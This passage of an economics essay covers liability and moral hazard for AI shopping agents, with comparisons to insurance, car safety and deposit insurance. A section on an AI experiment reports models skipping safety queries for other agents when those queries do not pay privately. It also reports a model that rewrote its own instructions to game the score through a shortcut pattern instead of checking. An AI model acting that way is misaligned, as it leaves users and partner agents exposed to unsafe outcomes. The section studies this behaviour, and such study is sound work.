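| Party | When it bears the 400 dollars | What it can do | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Bank transfer, stablecoin, registered agent under Visa's rule, or an order the buyer approved | Switch to another agent | Results of a few personal purchases |
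| Merchant | Ordinary card dispute it cannot rebut | Block agents or decline their orders | Orders and disputes, but often not the buyer's instructions |
| Card-issuing bank | Successful fraud claim on an authenticated agent purchase | Restrict agents' use of its cards | Claims by its own cardholders |
| Card network | American Express under its announced promise; Visa does not bear it | Refuse or remove an agent's registration | Disputes about one agent across many merchants |
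| Developer | Only by contract or where the law requires it | Retrain or repair the agent | Potentially the instructions, the agent's reasoning and the order |

Buyers can't easily select agents for reliability, because each buyer sees few serious errors. Suppose one agent makes a serious error in every 1,000 purchases and a rival makes two. Over a year, a user who buys 50 things has a 95% chance of seeing no error from the first agent and a 90% chance of seeing none from the second. Users are more likely to choose an agent on speed, price or convenience, which are easy to notice.

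Merchants see more orders, but they care about whether an order is disputed rather than whether the agent made a good decision. A merchant benefits when an agent overpays, as long as the agent's owner doesn't complain. In the bargaining markets described earlier, sellers earned more when their buyers were inconsistent. A merchant choosing which agents to admit might therefore select for agents whose mistakes go unnoticed.

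Merchants can also block agents indiscriminately. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers already ban AI agents from their platforms. Others may turn agents away by accident, because fraud filters can flag legitimate agent purchases, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. This puts pressure on agents to be recognizable to merchants' systems, which has little to do with how well they choose.

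Merchants can have a reason to turn careless agents away even when a safety net covers their losses. Card networks monitor merchants whose customers dispute too many payments, and a dispute counts even if an insurer or vendor pays the merchant back. Visa's standard trigger in the US is a ratio of 1.5%, for merchants with at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records a month. Chargeflow illustrates the risk with a simplified ratio of disputes to orders. If customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agent orders, the overall rate reaches 1.5% when agents place about 17% of all orders. The 6% is invented, and according to Chargeflow no public source reports a dispute rate for agent orders.

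Networks could select agents much more accurately than buyers could. Over a million purchases, the two agents in the earlier example would make about 1,000 and 2,000 errors, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. But a network would see only the errors that led to disputes, and would often not know what caused them. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* similarly points out that Visa's rules preserve a record of the transaction but not the reasoning that led to it.

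A developer may be able to trace how a request for Friday led, through the agent's reasoning, to an order for Saturday. It can then correct the error for every user, while merchants and users can only refuse the agent or stop using it.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement wherever the law first placed the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, now called the cheapest cost avoider. The two ideas are compatible because the choice of legal rule matters most when contracts are hard to make.

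Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, losing 400 dollars each time. The losses come to 400,000 dollars a year, or 40 cents per purchase. Users could catch every error by checking each order, but each check would take 50 cents' worth of their time. The developer could prevent the errors for 100,000 dollars a year.

If users bear the losses, they won't check for errors, because checking costs more than it saves, and together they lose $400,000. A developer that has to bear the losses instead stops the errors by spending $100,000. Venues can do little in either case because they don't know which day the buyer asked for.

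Under Coase's argument, the developer could still have a reason to prevent errors when users bear the losses. Users could pay the developer 20 cents per purchase in return for a promise to cover every error. The developer would collect 200,000 dollars, spend half of it on prevention and keep the rest, while users would pay half of what they would otherwise lose. Because both sides gain, the developer would fix the agent regardless of who was legally liable, as long as bargaining cost nothing.

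In practice, users cannot easily negotiate such a deal or verify an agent's error rate. Businesses are now negotiating standards for agent payments, but Wagman argues that private standards are structurally weak on liability because each party would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Wagman therefore proposes deciding in advance who bears it, for example by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry set a precedent when it moved to chips and made the party that had not adopted the technology liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

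Sometimes the user or a third party, rather than the developer, is the cheapest cost avoider. A user who asks for "nice tickets for the weekend" could easily add the word "Friday". If the venue's website lists the wrong date, the venue can correct it more easily than anyone else. American Express's exclusion of subjective requests similarly leaves users to bear the cost of their own vague instructions.

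In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent follows every instruction but books a connecting flight that leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could have specified a longer connection, but nobody can list every condition that makes a ticket usable. The developer is probably the cheapest cost avoider here too, because it could teach its agent about connection times once for all its users.

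### How much of the cost reaches the developer

Contracts can move losses to the developer. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk of disputes to the agent's platform, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. FBT Gibbons advises banks to secure indemnities and audit rights from AI providers, because nonbank providers generally don't have to meet the model-testing requirements that banks face. A user can also sue a platform for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, but few people would sue over 400 dollars, and the outcome depends on what the user asked for and what records exist.

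Without a contract, errors cost the developer money mainly when users leave. In the example above, suppose one in ten users who suffer an error cancels a subscription worth 600 dollars in future profit. The developer then loses an average of 60 dollars per error, or 60,000 dollars a year. Preventing the errors would cost it 100,000 dollars, so it has no financial reason to do so, although the errors cost its users 400,000 dollars.

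Refunds can weaken this pressure further. If venues refund every user and only one in 50 then leaves, the developer's loss falls to 12,000 dollars. The errors now cost venues 400,000 dollars, but venues cannot repair the agent. A contract that charged the developer 100 dollars for each error would give it enough financial reason to fix the agent, even if refunded users stayed.

Reputation could also give developers some reason to prevent errors if users could compare error rates, but someone would have to publish them. Losing Visa's approval would be more serious, since a developer could then lose customers who had never experienced an error. The strength of that threat depends on how readily Visa withdraws approval and how many purchases it sees.

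A developer may also earn money from merchants, and so might profit from some of the purchases its users regret. Wagman reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet transactions at launch, but warns that a platform earning fees or advertising income from merchants would have a conflict of interest its users could not see.

Making the developer liable does not guarantee better decisions either, because the developer can ask the user to approve every order. Goodwin acknowledges that asking users to review the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk of disputes but make the product less attractive. In the example, the developer could shift responsibility to users by adding a confirmation screen for almost nothing. Checking would then cost users 50 cents to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents, so most would reasonably approve without looking. The developer would have avoided liability without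 fixing the agent.

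## Moral hazard when someone else pays

A concertgoer who expects a refund for an AI agent's mistakes has less reason to check the date before the agent buys the ticket. This is moral hazard, and it arises only if care lowers the expected loss, care burdens the person who takes it, and the party that bears the loss cannot make its payment depend on that care. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, point out that a policy specifying every precaution in advance would leave no moral hazard, but no car insurance policy can specify how closely a driver watches the road.

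People can become careless before a loss or after it. A homeowner with fire insurance may put off fixing faulty wiring, and a patient with health insurance may ask for more treatment once ill. Someone using an AI agent may give it vague instructions before a loss, or afterward fail to cancel a wrong order while the shop still allows it.

### What resembles moral hazard

Adverse selection can produce the same pattern of claims as moral hazard, but it begins before anyone signs a contract. Suppose a card company covers agents' errors for a fee, and the people who sign up are mostly those whose agents were already unreliable. The company will pay many claims even though nobody has become less careful. It didn't know how reliable its customers' agents were when they signed up, whereas with moral hazard it doesn't know what customers do once they are covered. A simple comparison of insured and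 uninsured people mixes the two effects, so good evidence on moral hazard usually requires a lottery or other chance event that decides who gets protection.

Fraud requires a lie, such as claiming to have asked for Friday tickets after asking for Saturday ones. Someone who was careless can describe everything truthfully and still collect a refund. An honest error would have happened with or without the coverage. It is often impossible to tell from one wrong ticket whether the buyer would have been more careful without a refund. A rise in error rates caused by more generous protection is more reliable evidence of moral hazard.

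Protection that isn't called insurance can also create moral hazard. On some cryptocurrency futures exchanges, winning traders give up part of their profits when losing traders cannot cover their losses. Chitra (2026) argues in *Autodeleveraging* that this gives losing traders a reason to take more risk.

### The trade-off between insurance and incentives

Insurers were using the term "moral hazard" by the late nineteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow brought it into economic theory in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Ideally, insurance would cover only events outside the insured person's control. Arrow observed that in practice such events can never be perfectly separated from those the person can influence, since carelessness affects the chance of a fire and a few people commit arson. Medical bills depend on the choice of doctor as well as on the illness. Arrow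 still considered the case for insurance overwhelming, and thought the government should provide it where markets had failed to.

Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete coverage may not be best even for people who dislike risk. An insured patient who uses more care raises everyone's premiums but pays only a tiny part of the increase. Pauly called this extra use a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior." Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* reproduces the passage and Arrow's reply, which conceded the point.

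Suppose care costs 2 dollars and cuts the chance of a 100-dollar loss from 10% to 5%. Care then saves 5 dollars on average, so an uninsured person will take it. If an insurer covers a share s of the loss, the person's own saving is only 5(1 − s) dollars. Care pays when 5(1 − s) is at least 2, which means that s can be at most 60%. An insurer that breaks even has to set its premium with this in mind:

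| Share insured | Takes care? | Premium | Average uninsured loss | Cost of care | Total average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | $0 | $5.00 | $2 | $7 |
| 60% | Yes | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2 | $7 |
| 61% | No | $6.10 | $3.90 | $0 | $10 |
| 100% | No | $10.00 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

Raising coverage from 60% to 61% more than doubles the premium because the insurer expects twice as many losses. But a person with 60% coverage still has a 5% chance of losing 40 dollars. Full coverage removes that risk and costs 3 dollars more on average, and someone who could not afford to lose 40 dollars might reasonably choose it.

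*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyzes insurers that can observe care and insurers that cannot. In the example, an insurer that could observe care would offer full coverage for 5 dollars on condition that the customer took care. The customer would pay 7 dollars in total and face no risk. The extra 3 dollars in the last row of the table is therefore the cost of the insurer being unable to see what the customer does. Arnott and Stiglitz note that people in this position normally take less care than is socially desirable, but that this alone does not prove that a regulator with no better information could improve matters.

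Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out the best contract for a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine is likely to run. If the owner could observe the effort, the repairman would receive a fixed wage and bear no risk. Because the owner sees only how long the machine runs, pay has to rise with that time. In the numerical example, the best such contract gets only half as much effort as the owner would get if effort were observable, and the repairman's pay depends partly on luck.

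Holmstrom also proves that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. The authenticated statement of what a buyer wants that American Express plans to require is an example. It shows whether the buyer specified a date, but not whether the buyer read the order before approving it.

Insurers raise premiums after claims, but repeated dealings do not always solve the problem. According to Parra and Winter, a series of short contracts helps when the insurer cannot see the customer's conduct and customers also differ in ways it cannot see, because avoiding an accident today makes a customer look like a better risk tomorrow. The series does nothing if conduct is the only thing the insurer cannot see.

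### How much protected people change their behavior

Health insurance provides strong evidence of a large effect. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, so winners and losers were initially similar. *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Finkelstein, 2014) reviews the evidence since Arrow's article, and Econlib (2015) quotes the conclusion that Medicaid raises annual medical spending by about 25%. Some of that increase paid for care that winners needed and could not otherwise have afforded, so it was not all waste. Econlib adds that the main benefit seems to have been less depression rather than better physical health.

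Car safety is a less exact parallel. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver without shifting the harm to anyone else, so driving faster because of it is not strictly moral hazard, except toward pedestrians. But how drivers respond to seat belts does show whether people take less care when their mistakes hurt them less.

Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the US began regulating car safety. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman concluded that additional deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. Later estimates were mostly smaller. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting behavior, but the direct benefits of the safety devices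 appeared to be much larger. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behavior.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found offsetting behavior but relied on national or state totals, which make it hard to separate the effect of a safety device from the effect of the kind of driver who has one. Using data on individual drivers, they found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers offset the extra safety by driving less cautiously.

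The evidence on seat belts points the other way. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from 1983 to 1997 and found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. It found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. The laws were associated with a 4% to 6% fall in deaths among people in cars. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) added 22 years of data. FORRT's replication database gives the updated figure as 5% to 9% for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

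Racing drivers responded much more strongly to safer cars. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that drivers became so much more reckless that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

These differences probably depend mainly on how much people gain from taking risks. A racing driver can win by braking later, while a commuter saves a minute or two. The harm that protection does not cover also matters, since a crash is still frightening and painful for a driver wearing a seat belt.

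In the example with the 100-dollar loss, suppose the accident also wastes 50 dollars' worth of the person's time, which nobody refunds. Care then saves 5% of 50 dollars, or 2.50 dollars, so it is worth its cost of 2 dollars even with full insurance. Similarly, a full refund gives the buyer of the Saturday tickets back the 400 dollars but not the Friday concert. Refunds may therefore do little to make buyers careless about large or important purchases. They are more likely to make buyers careless about small purchases that are easy to replace, where little besides money is at stake.

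### Protection and learning

These studies mostly measure how people behave while they have protection. In *Government Regulation of Irrationality* (2006), the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Gregory Mitchell argue that protection can also have a slower effect, which they call a cognitive hazard. People who rarely face the consequences of their choices have less reason to develop good judgment, so a rule meant to help people who make bad decisions may keep them from improving. Klick and Mitchell draw on research in psychology and economics, but they do not measure how much skill consumers lose under any particular protection.

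In *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2008), Sumit Agarwal and co-authors examined four million monthly credit card statements for late, cash-advance and over-limit fees. Paying a fee one month reduced the likelihood of paying one the next month by about 40%, and fee payments fell by 75% over the first few years of an account. But people also forgot, and the effect of paying a fee faded by about 10% a month, which would leave only 28% of it after a year.

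If lessons fade this quickly, people stay careful partly because they keep making occasional mistakes and paying for them. A safety net that silently reversed every fee would remove both the cost and the reminder, but a refund with a clear notice would keep the reminder. The money-pump experiments described earlier suggest that people can learn from explanations at no cost to themselves. The credit card study did not test refunds, so it does not show how much people would still learn if their fees were refunded.

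### Consumers who stop comparing prices

Protection can also harm people who remain careful. Arrow noted that insurance removes the incentive to shop around for cheaper hospital and surgical care. *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed* (2009), by Mark Armstrong, John Vickers and Jidong Zhou, models a related problem in which a price cap protects consumers from the worst deals but gives them less reason to look for good ones.

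To illustrate the effect, suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 100 dollars to every customer. The numbers in this example do not come from the article. A customer can compare both prices, which takes 7 dollars' worth of effort, or pick a shop at random. A high price earns more from customers who don't compare, while a low price attracts those who do, so in equilibrium each shop varies its price unpredictably.

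Let P be the highest price a shop can charge and σ the fraction of customers who compare prices. A shop that charges P sells only to its half of the customers who don't compare, so it earns P(1 − σ)/2 per customer in the market. In equilibrium, a shop must earn the same amount at every price it uses. The two shops together therefore earn P(1 − σ) per customer, which is the average price paid.

Customers compare until doing so saves exactly 7 dollars. With no cap, P is 100 and about 90% of customers compare, so the average price is about 9.80 dollars. Now suppose a regulator caps the price at 75 dollars. Prices vary less, comparing becomes less worthwhile, and the share who compare falls to 80%. The average price rises to 75 × 0.2 = 15 dollars. With a cap of 60 dollars, comparing never saves 7 dollars, so nobody does it and both shops charge 60. (The model has another equilibrium, in which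 nobody compares even without a cap and both shops charge 100.)

This result depends on everyone having the same cost of comparing prices. If the same 90% of buyers kept comparing prices under the 75-dollar cap, the cap would lower the average price by a quarter. The model still shows that careful buyers keep prices down for careless ones. If refunds for overpayment led most AI agents to stop comparing prices, the agents that still compared might face higher prices too.

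### An AI agent that owns nothing

An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so it cannot bear a loss even if a contract makes it liable. Parra and Winter describe limited liability, which restricts how much a party can lose, as an alternative to insurance against large losses. Like insurance, it weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a company has no insurance and is legally responsible for the whole 100-dollar loss, but owns only 30 dollars. Taking care costs 2 dollars and saves the company only 5% of 30 dollars, or 1.50, so it is not worthwhile. In this example, anyone who owns less than 40 dollars has too little at stake to take care, and an agent that owns nothing is in the same position as someone with full insurance.

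Taking care is also probably not a burden to an agent. Holmstrom's result depends on effort being unpleasant for whoever makes it, and if it isn't, a fixed wage works well. When an agent checks a date before buying a ticket, its developer or user pays for the computation. Training could still produce something like a dislike of effort, for example if the developer rewards quick answers, but we should not assume that a model cuts corners for the reasons an insured driver does.

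Moral hazard is easier to identify in the people around the agent. Users have less reason to give precise instructions and review orders when they can get a refund. Developers can test their agents and pay for extra checking, but they can also spend less where customers will not notice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) cites work by Saig and colleagues on providers that secretly substitute cheaper computation for the better model the customer is paying for, and on contracts that tie payment to results.

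When both the user and the developer can reduce errors, dividing the loss between them may not give both enough reason to do so. Suppose an error costs 100 dollars and each can lower its probability by 5 percentage points. If care costs each of them 2 dollars, each has to bear at least 40% of the loss to make care worthwhile, and an even split works. If it costs 3 dollars, each has to bear at least 60%, which no division of the loss can achieve, even though both precautions save more than they cost. Holmström proved a general version of this result for teams in 1982. Possible solutions include monitoring, or penalties that add up to more than the loss.

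### How models respond to stated incentives

A language model can respond to an incentive described to it even if it has nothing to gain or lose. Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game tests this. Two agents each choose among several options with visible scores. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can give up some reward to make a query that reveals the other's unsafe option and then post a warning, or it can skip the query and answer a separate question for a reward of 0.35. The agents' combined reward is highest when both choose their highest-scoring safe option.

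To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team always succeeded if the model queried and always failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1.00, and the model received a stated share of that. If a query cost k, querying was worth it for the model only if its share was at least 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.10, the boundary was 45%, so a model with a 40% share lost 0.05 by querying, while the team as a whole gained 0.55.

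The share works like the uninsured part of the loss in the 60% example, where care is worthwhile only if the person bears at least 40% of the loss. Malenfant tried 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each, or 3,015 per model. The table's boundary error is the average gap between the predicted share and the share at which the model began to query more than half the time.

| Model | Boundary error | Queried when it did not pay | Queried when it paid |
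|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 70.2% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | No boundary | 97.9% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private incentive almost exactly. Fable 5 queried in 1,366 of the 1,395 cases where it had no private incentive to. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misunderstood them. In its written explanations, it typically acknowledged that skipping the query had a higher payoff and said it would not skip it because the other agent would make an unsafe choice. These explanations may not reveal the cause of the behavior, but they fit it well.

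Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted boundary, querying in only 14.8% of cases just below it. It queried more often further below, where querying required a larger private sacrifice. A model with a small boundary error can therefore still act against its private incentive away from the boundary.

If a refund affected models as a low share did in this game, Sol and Nemotron would stop checking once it no longer benefited them, and Fable 5 would nearly always keep checking. That assumption is doubtful because the game has no refunds or insurance, and querying protects another agent rather than preventing the model's own mistake. A refund also can't influence a model that doesn't know about it, but a user or developer who tells the model "don't worry, any errors are refundable" might make it careless.

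Fable 5's caution did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was another agent and it had to send and use the warnings itself. It queried 55.6% of the time when queries were free, 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and never when they cost 0.40. The team never succeeded at any of the nine query costs tested, partly because the model often failed to answer in the required format.

Group size also affected how often some models queried. Opus queried 90% of the time with two agents but only 14.7% of the time with ten. Success required every agent to choose correctly, so a single query was less likely to affect the outcome in a large group. Sol still queried 96% of the time with ten agents.

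Malenfant also let the models revise their own instructions to raise the game's score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the option with the highest visible score was always unsafe, so it could choose correctly without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the lowest-scoring option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in those two settings.

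A different training method credited queries only when they improved the result, and used matched cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Muse then queried and succeeded every time in all three settings. Malenfant could build those matched cases because the game's designer knows which option is unsafe, but a developer whose customers quietly receive refunds may not know which purchases were mistakes.

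## Deposit insurance and the loss of market discipline

When merchants or card companies quietly refund an AI agent's mistakes, the agent's users have less reason to watch it. Bank customers with insured deposits similarly have less reason to watch their bank, and economists have evidence going back more than a century on how banks respond.

### Why governments insure deposits

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. Suppose 100 people each deposit 100 dollars. The bank keeps 2,000 dollars in cash and lends 8,000 to sound borrowers, but it would get only 4,000 for the loans if it had to sell them today. The cash is enough to repay 20 depositors, but if all 100 ask for their money at once, the bank can raise only 6,000 dollars, so it pays the first 60 in line and the other 40 get nothing.

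A depositor should leave their money in the bank if they expect others to do the same, but withdraw it quickly if they expect a run. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. In a 1983 model, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a run can destroy a bank even if its loans are good. If the government promises to repay every depositor, nobody needs to run, so the bank can hold its loans until borrowers repay them and the promise costs nothing.

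Deposit insurance prevents runs only if depositors believe the insurer will pay. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) point out in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* that even a small chance of the insurer running out of money gives depositors a reason to withdraw before others do. They also note that the banks in Diamond and Dybvig's model hold only riskless assets, so the model leaves out any effect of insurance on how banks invest.

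### Monitoring and influence

The economists Robert Bliss and Mark Flannery divide market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means finding out how much risk a bank is taking. Influence means getting the bank to change its behavior, for example by demanding a higher interest rate or refusing to renew a loan.

Depositors discipline a bank by monitoring its finances and withdrawing their money if it takes too much risk, but either step can fail without the other. A saver who has locked money into a five-year deposit may read every report the bank publishes and still be unable to withdraw. A company that keeps its payroll in an ordinary account can withdraw its money within minutes, but may never look at the bank's finances. Full insurance removes the reason to monitor or withdraw, because depositors get the same amount back however the bank behaves.

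### A gamble that pays the owners

Suppose a bank owes 95 dollars to insured depositors. It can follow a safe plan that yields 100 dollars, or take a gamble that yields 130 or 60 with equal chance.

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | $100 | $130 | $60 | $95 |
| Depositors receive | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Owners receive | $5 | $35 | $0 | $17.50 |
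| Insurer pays | $0 | $0 | $35 | $17.50 |

The gamble lowers the expected value of the bank's assets by $5 but raises the owners' expected payoff from $5 to $17.50. The owners gain at the insurer's expense, which economists call risk-shifting.

Even without insurance, limited liability would tempt the owners to gamble, because they can walk away when the bank cannot pay its debts. But the depositors would bear the 35-dollar loss themselves. Insured depositors accept a promised repayment of 95 dollars under either plan. Uninsured depositors who knew about the gamble in advance and cared only about average returns would demand 130 dollars, since half of 130 plus half of 60 is 95. That would leave the owners with nothing even if the gamble succeeded, so they would choose the safe plan.

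Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the owners can sell the bank's assets to the insurer for 95 dollars. If the assets are worth V, the option pays the larger of 95 − V and zero, which is 35 dollars when the gamble fails and nothing otherwise.

Put options become more valuable when the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, so a bank can get more out of its insurance by making riskier loans or by funding them with less of its owners' money. A premium that matched the risk would remove this advantage. If the insurer charged the owners $17.50 in advance for the gamble and nothing for the safe plan, they would expect to make nothing from the gamble and $5 from the safe plan. A flat premium would not change which plan they preferred. However, the insurer can charge by risk only if it can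 see which plan the bank is following.

### The state insurance funds of the early 20th century

Eight US states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before federal insurance began in 1933. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used these laws to test how insurance changes banks' behavior. The laws covered state-chartered banks. National banks, which had federal charters, often operated in the same towns, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could not join. Member banks typically paid a very small fraction of their deposits each year, and more in an emergency, into a fund that the state did not guarantee.

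A good harvest, rather than insurance, could have caused changes at insured banks after the laws passed. Calomiris and Jaremski therefore compared those changes with changes at national banks in the same states, which faced the same harvests. But state banks might have been growing differently from national banks everywhere, for instance because they could lend more freely against land. To account for this, they also compared state and national banks in neighboring states without insurance. The estimated effect of insurance is the difference that remains after both comparisons.

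Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect until new legislation activated them in 1911 and 1916. Deposits at their state banks jumped relative to those at national banks only after the insurance became active, so the economic conditions that led to the laws probably did not cause the growth.

The bank-by-bank estimates cover 1900 to 1920 and draw on insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota. Insurance raised these banks' deposits by about 31% and their loans by about 25% relative to the comparison banks. National banks in the insured states lost about 14% of their deposits. Insured banks also became more vulnerable to failure. Their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, fell by 2.6 percentage points as a share of assets, and their cash fell by 3.5 points. Nearby national banks raised their capital by 2.1 points and their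 cash by 4.2 points.

Calomiris and Jaremski also tested whether depositors were monitoring their banks. Uninsured state banks attracted more deposits when they had more capital, and fewer when they had lent out a larger share of their assets or held more foreclosed property. At insured banks, these relationships nearly disappeared, and only capital still had a detectable effect.

Much of the extra risk that insured banks took depended on the opportunity created by rising crop prices. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of World War I, and insured banks expanded most in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose. When Calomiris and Jaremski controlled for local crop values, the estimated effect of insurance on deposits fell from about 31% to 11% and was no longer statistically significant. In the years before the war, insurance had lowered banks' capital by 2.2 percentage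 points but their cash by only 0.4, so the moral hazard would have seemed slight to anyone who judged the funds in 1913 by the banks' cash.

Kansas let its state banks choose whether to join its deposit insurance system, and at least 35% stayed out. In 1908, members already had less capital than nonmembers, at 22.5% of assets compared with 25.1%. By 1920, the ratios had fallen to 13.0% for members and 17.0% for nonmembers. The initial gap looks like adverse selection, since weaker banks had more to gain from insurance, and moral hazard may explain some of the later widening. The main estimates are based on changes within each bank to avoid confusing the two effects.

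### The collapse of the funds

Crop prices fell sharply in 1920 and 1921, and many farmers defaulted on their loans. As insured banks failed, the funds demanded extra payments from the survivors, and many solvent banks avoided these payments by switching to national charters. All eight funds became insolvent during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas.

Franklin Roosevelt warned in 1932, while running for president, that federal deposit insurance would make bankers and depositors careless and drain the Treasury. Congress created it the following year. Calomiris and Jaremski quote the warning in an earlier draft, which also describes a more successful system in Indiana before the Civil War. A small number of banks there were liable without limit for one another's debts, which gave each a reason to monitor the others, and they had the authority to supervise one another.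 Indiana's banks got through the panic of 1857 without suspending payments, whereas New York's fund, whose many members had little power over one another, collapsed.

Studies disagree on whether the later state funds made banks riskier. In 2015, Felipe Aldunate applied a similar method to three pairs of states and found that insured banks' deposits grew, but did not find that the banks took more risk or failed more often. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to Aldunate's smaller sample. Ching-Yi Chung and Gary Richardson found no overall rise in bank suspensions in states with insurance, but examiners there blamed fewer suspensions on runs and more on mismanagement. Insurance may therefore have prevented failures caused by runs while encouraging failures caused by mismanagement.

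### Evidence from other countries

In 2004, Russia began insuring households' deposits but not firms'. After a banking crisis in 1998, both groups had been putting less money into poorly capitalized banks. Alexei Karas, William Pyle and Koen Schoors found in 2013 that, once insured, households paid much less attention to a bank's capital than firms did.

In *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk* (2021), the same economists, Karas, Pyle and Schoors, asked whether banks took more risk as a result. They assumed that market discipline had weakened more at banks with more household deposits. Those banks had larger increases in several measures of risk, including their rate of failure. The result held when the researchers used state-owned and foreign-owned banks, which depositors had already regarded as safe, as a control group. That group was small, with 77 banks against nearly 1,200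 private domestic ones. Lending to households was also growing by more than 50% a year in the middle of the period, and banks that already served households may have been in the best position to join the boom.

Governments often adopt deposit insurance because their banks are in trouble, so comparisons across countries can't easily show whether insurance causes crises. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tried to get around this in 2002 by predicting each country's adoption of insurance from its neighbors' adoption, and found that insurance made a banking crisis more likely. Their method works only if neighbors' adoption has no other connection to the country's banks, which is doubtful because crises can spread across borders and countries often adopt insurance during them. In 2022, Charles Calomiris and Sophia Chen found that more generous insurance led banks to lend out more of their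 assets, but the evidence on whether it caused more crises was inconclusive.

Evidence from a single country avoids some of these difficulties. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer's *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?* examines the 2008 increase in the US deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor. The banks most affected invested more in risky commercial real estate loans.

Depositors sometimes discipline banks even when their deposits are insured. Maria Soledad Martinez Peria and Sergio Schmukler found in 2001 that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico withdrew money and demanded higher interest rates when banks were in distress. According to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, the two researchers attributed this to depositors not fully trusting the insurance. This is difficult for governments because doubts about insurance that lead depositors to monitor their banks can also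 cause a run on a sound bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 raises doubts about how well depositors monitor banks even when their own money is at risk. The bank was the 16th largest US lender, and most of its clients were companies with more than the insured $250,000. It held fixed-rate bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its depositors had a strong reason to notice, but they did not get the bank to reduce its risk in time. When they did act, they withdrew their money in a massive run, and the bank failed within two days.

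Perhaps few of the depositors were monitoring the bank. A company that uses a bank mainly to pay its staff may have nobody who can assess a bond portfolio, and each depositor can hope that a larger one will do so. Some may have expected a rescue, and the government did cover all deposits, including uninsured ones. Insuring depositors who don't monitor their bank removes less discipline than a model with well-informed depositors would suggest.

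### Why some insured banks take less risk

The sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung dispute the usual account of moral hazard in banking. Their article *Rethinking moral hazard* (2023) examines US banks from 1994 to 2015 and finds that government protection was more often associated with less risk-taking than with more. Greater dependence on insured deposits in particular was associated with less risk or made no difference, according to Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023). Pernell and Jung argue that banks take excessive risks when they struggle to make a profit, and that insured deposits relieve that pressure by providing a cheap and stable source of money.

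Their evidence on whether insurance changes how banks behave is weaker than that from the state funds, because cautious banks may prefer to fund themselves with insured deposits. But Pernell and Jung study a much more recent period, in which banks faced stricter rules, so their results may be a better guide to what insurance does under modern regulation.

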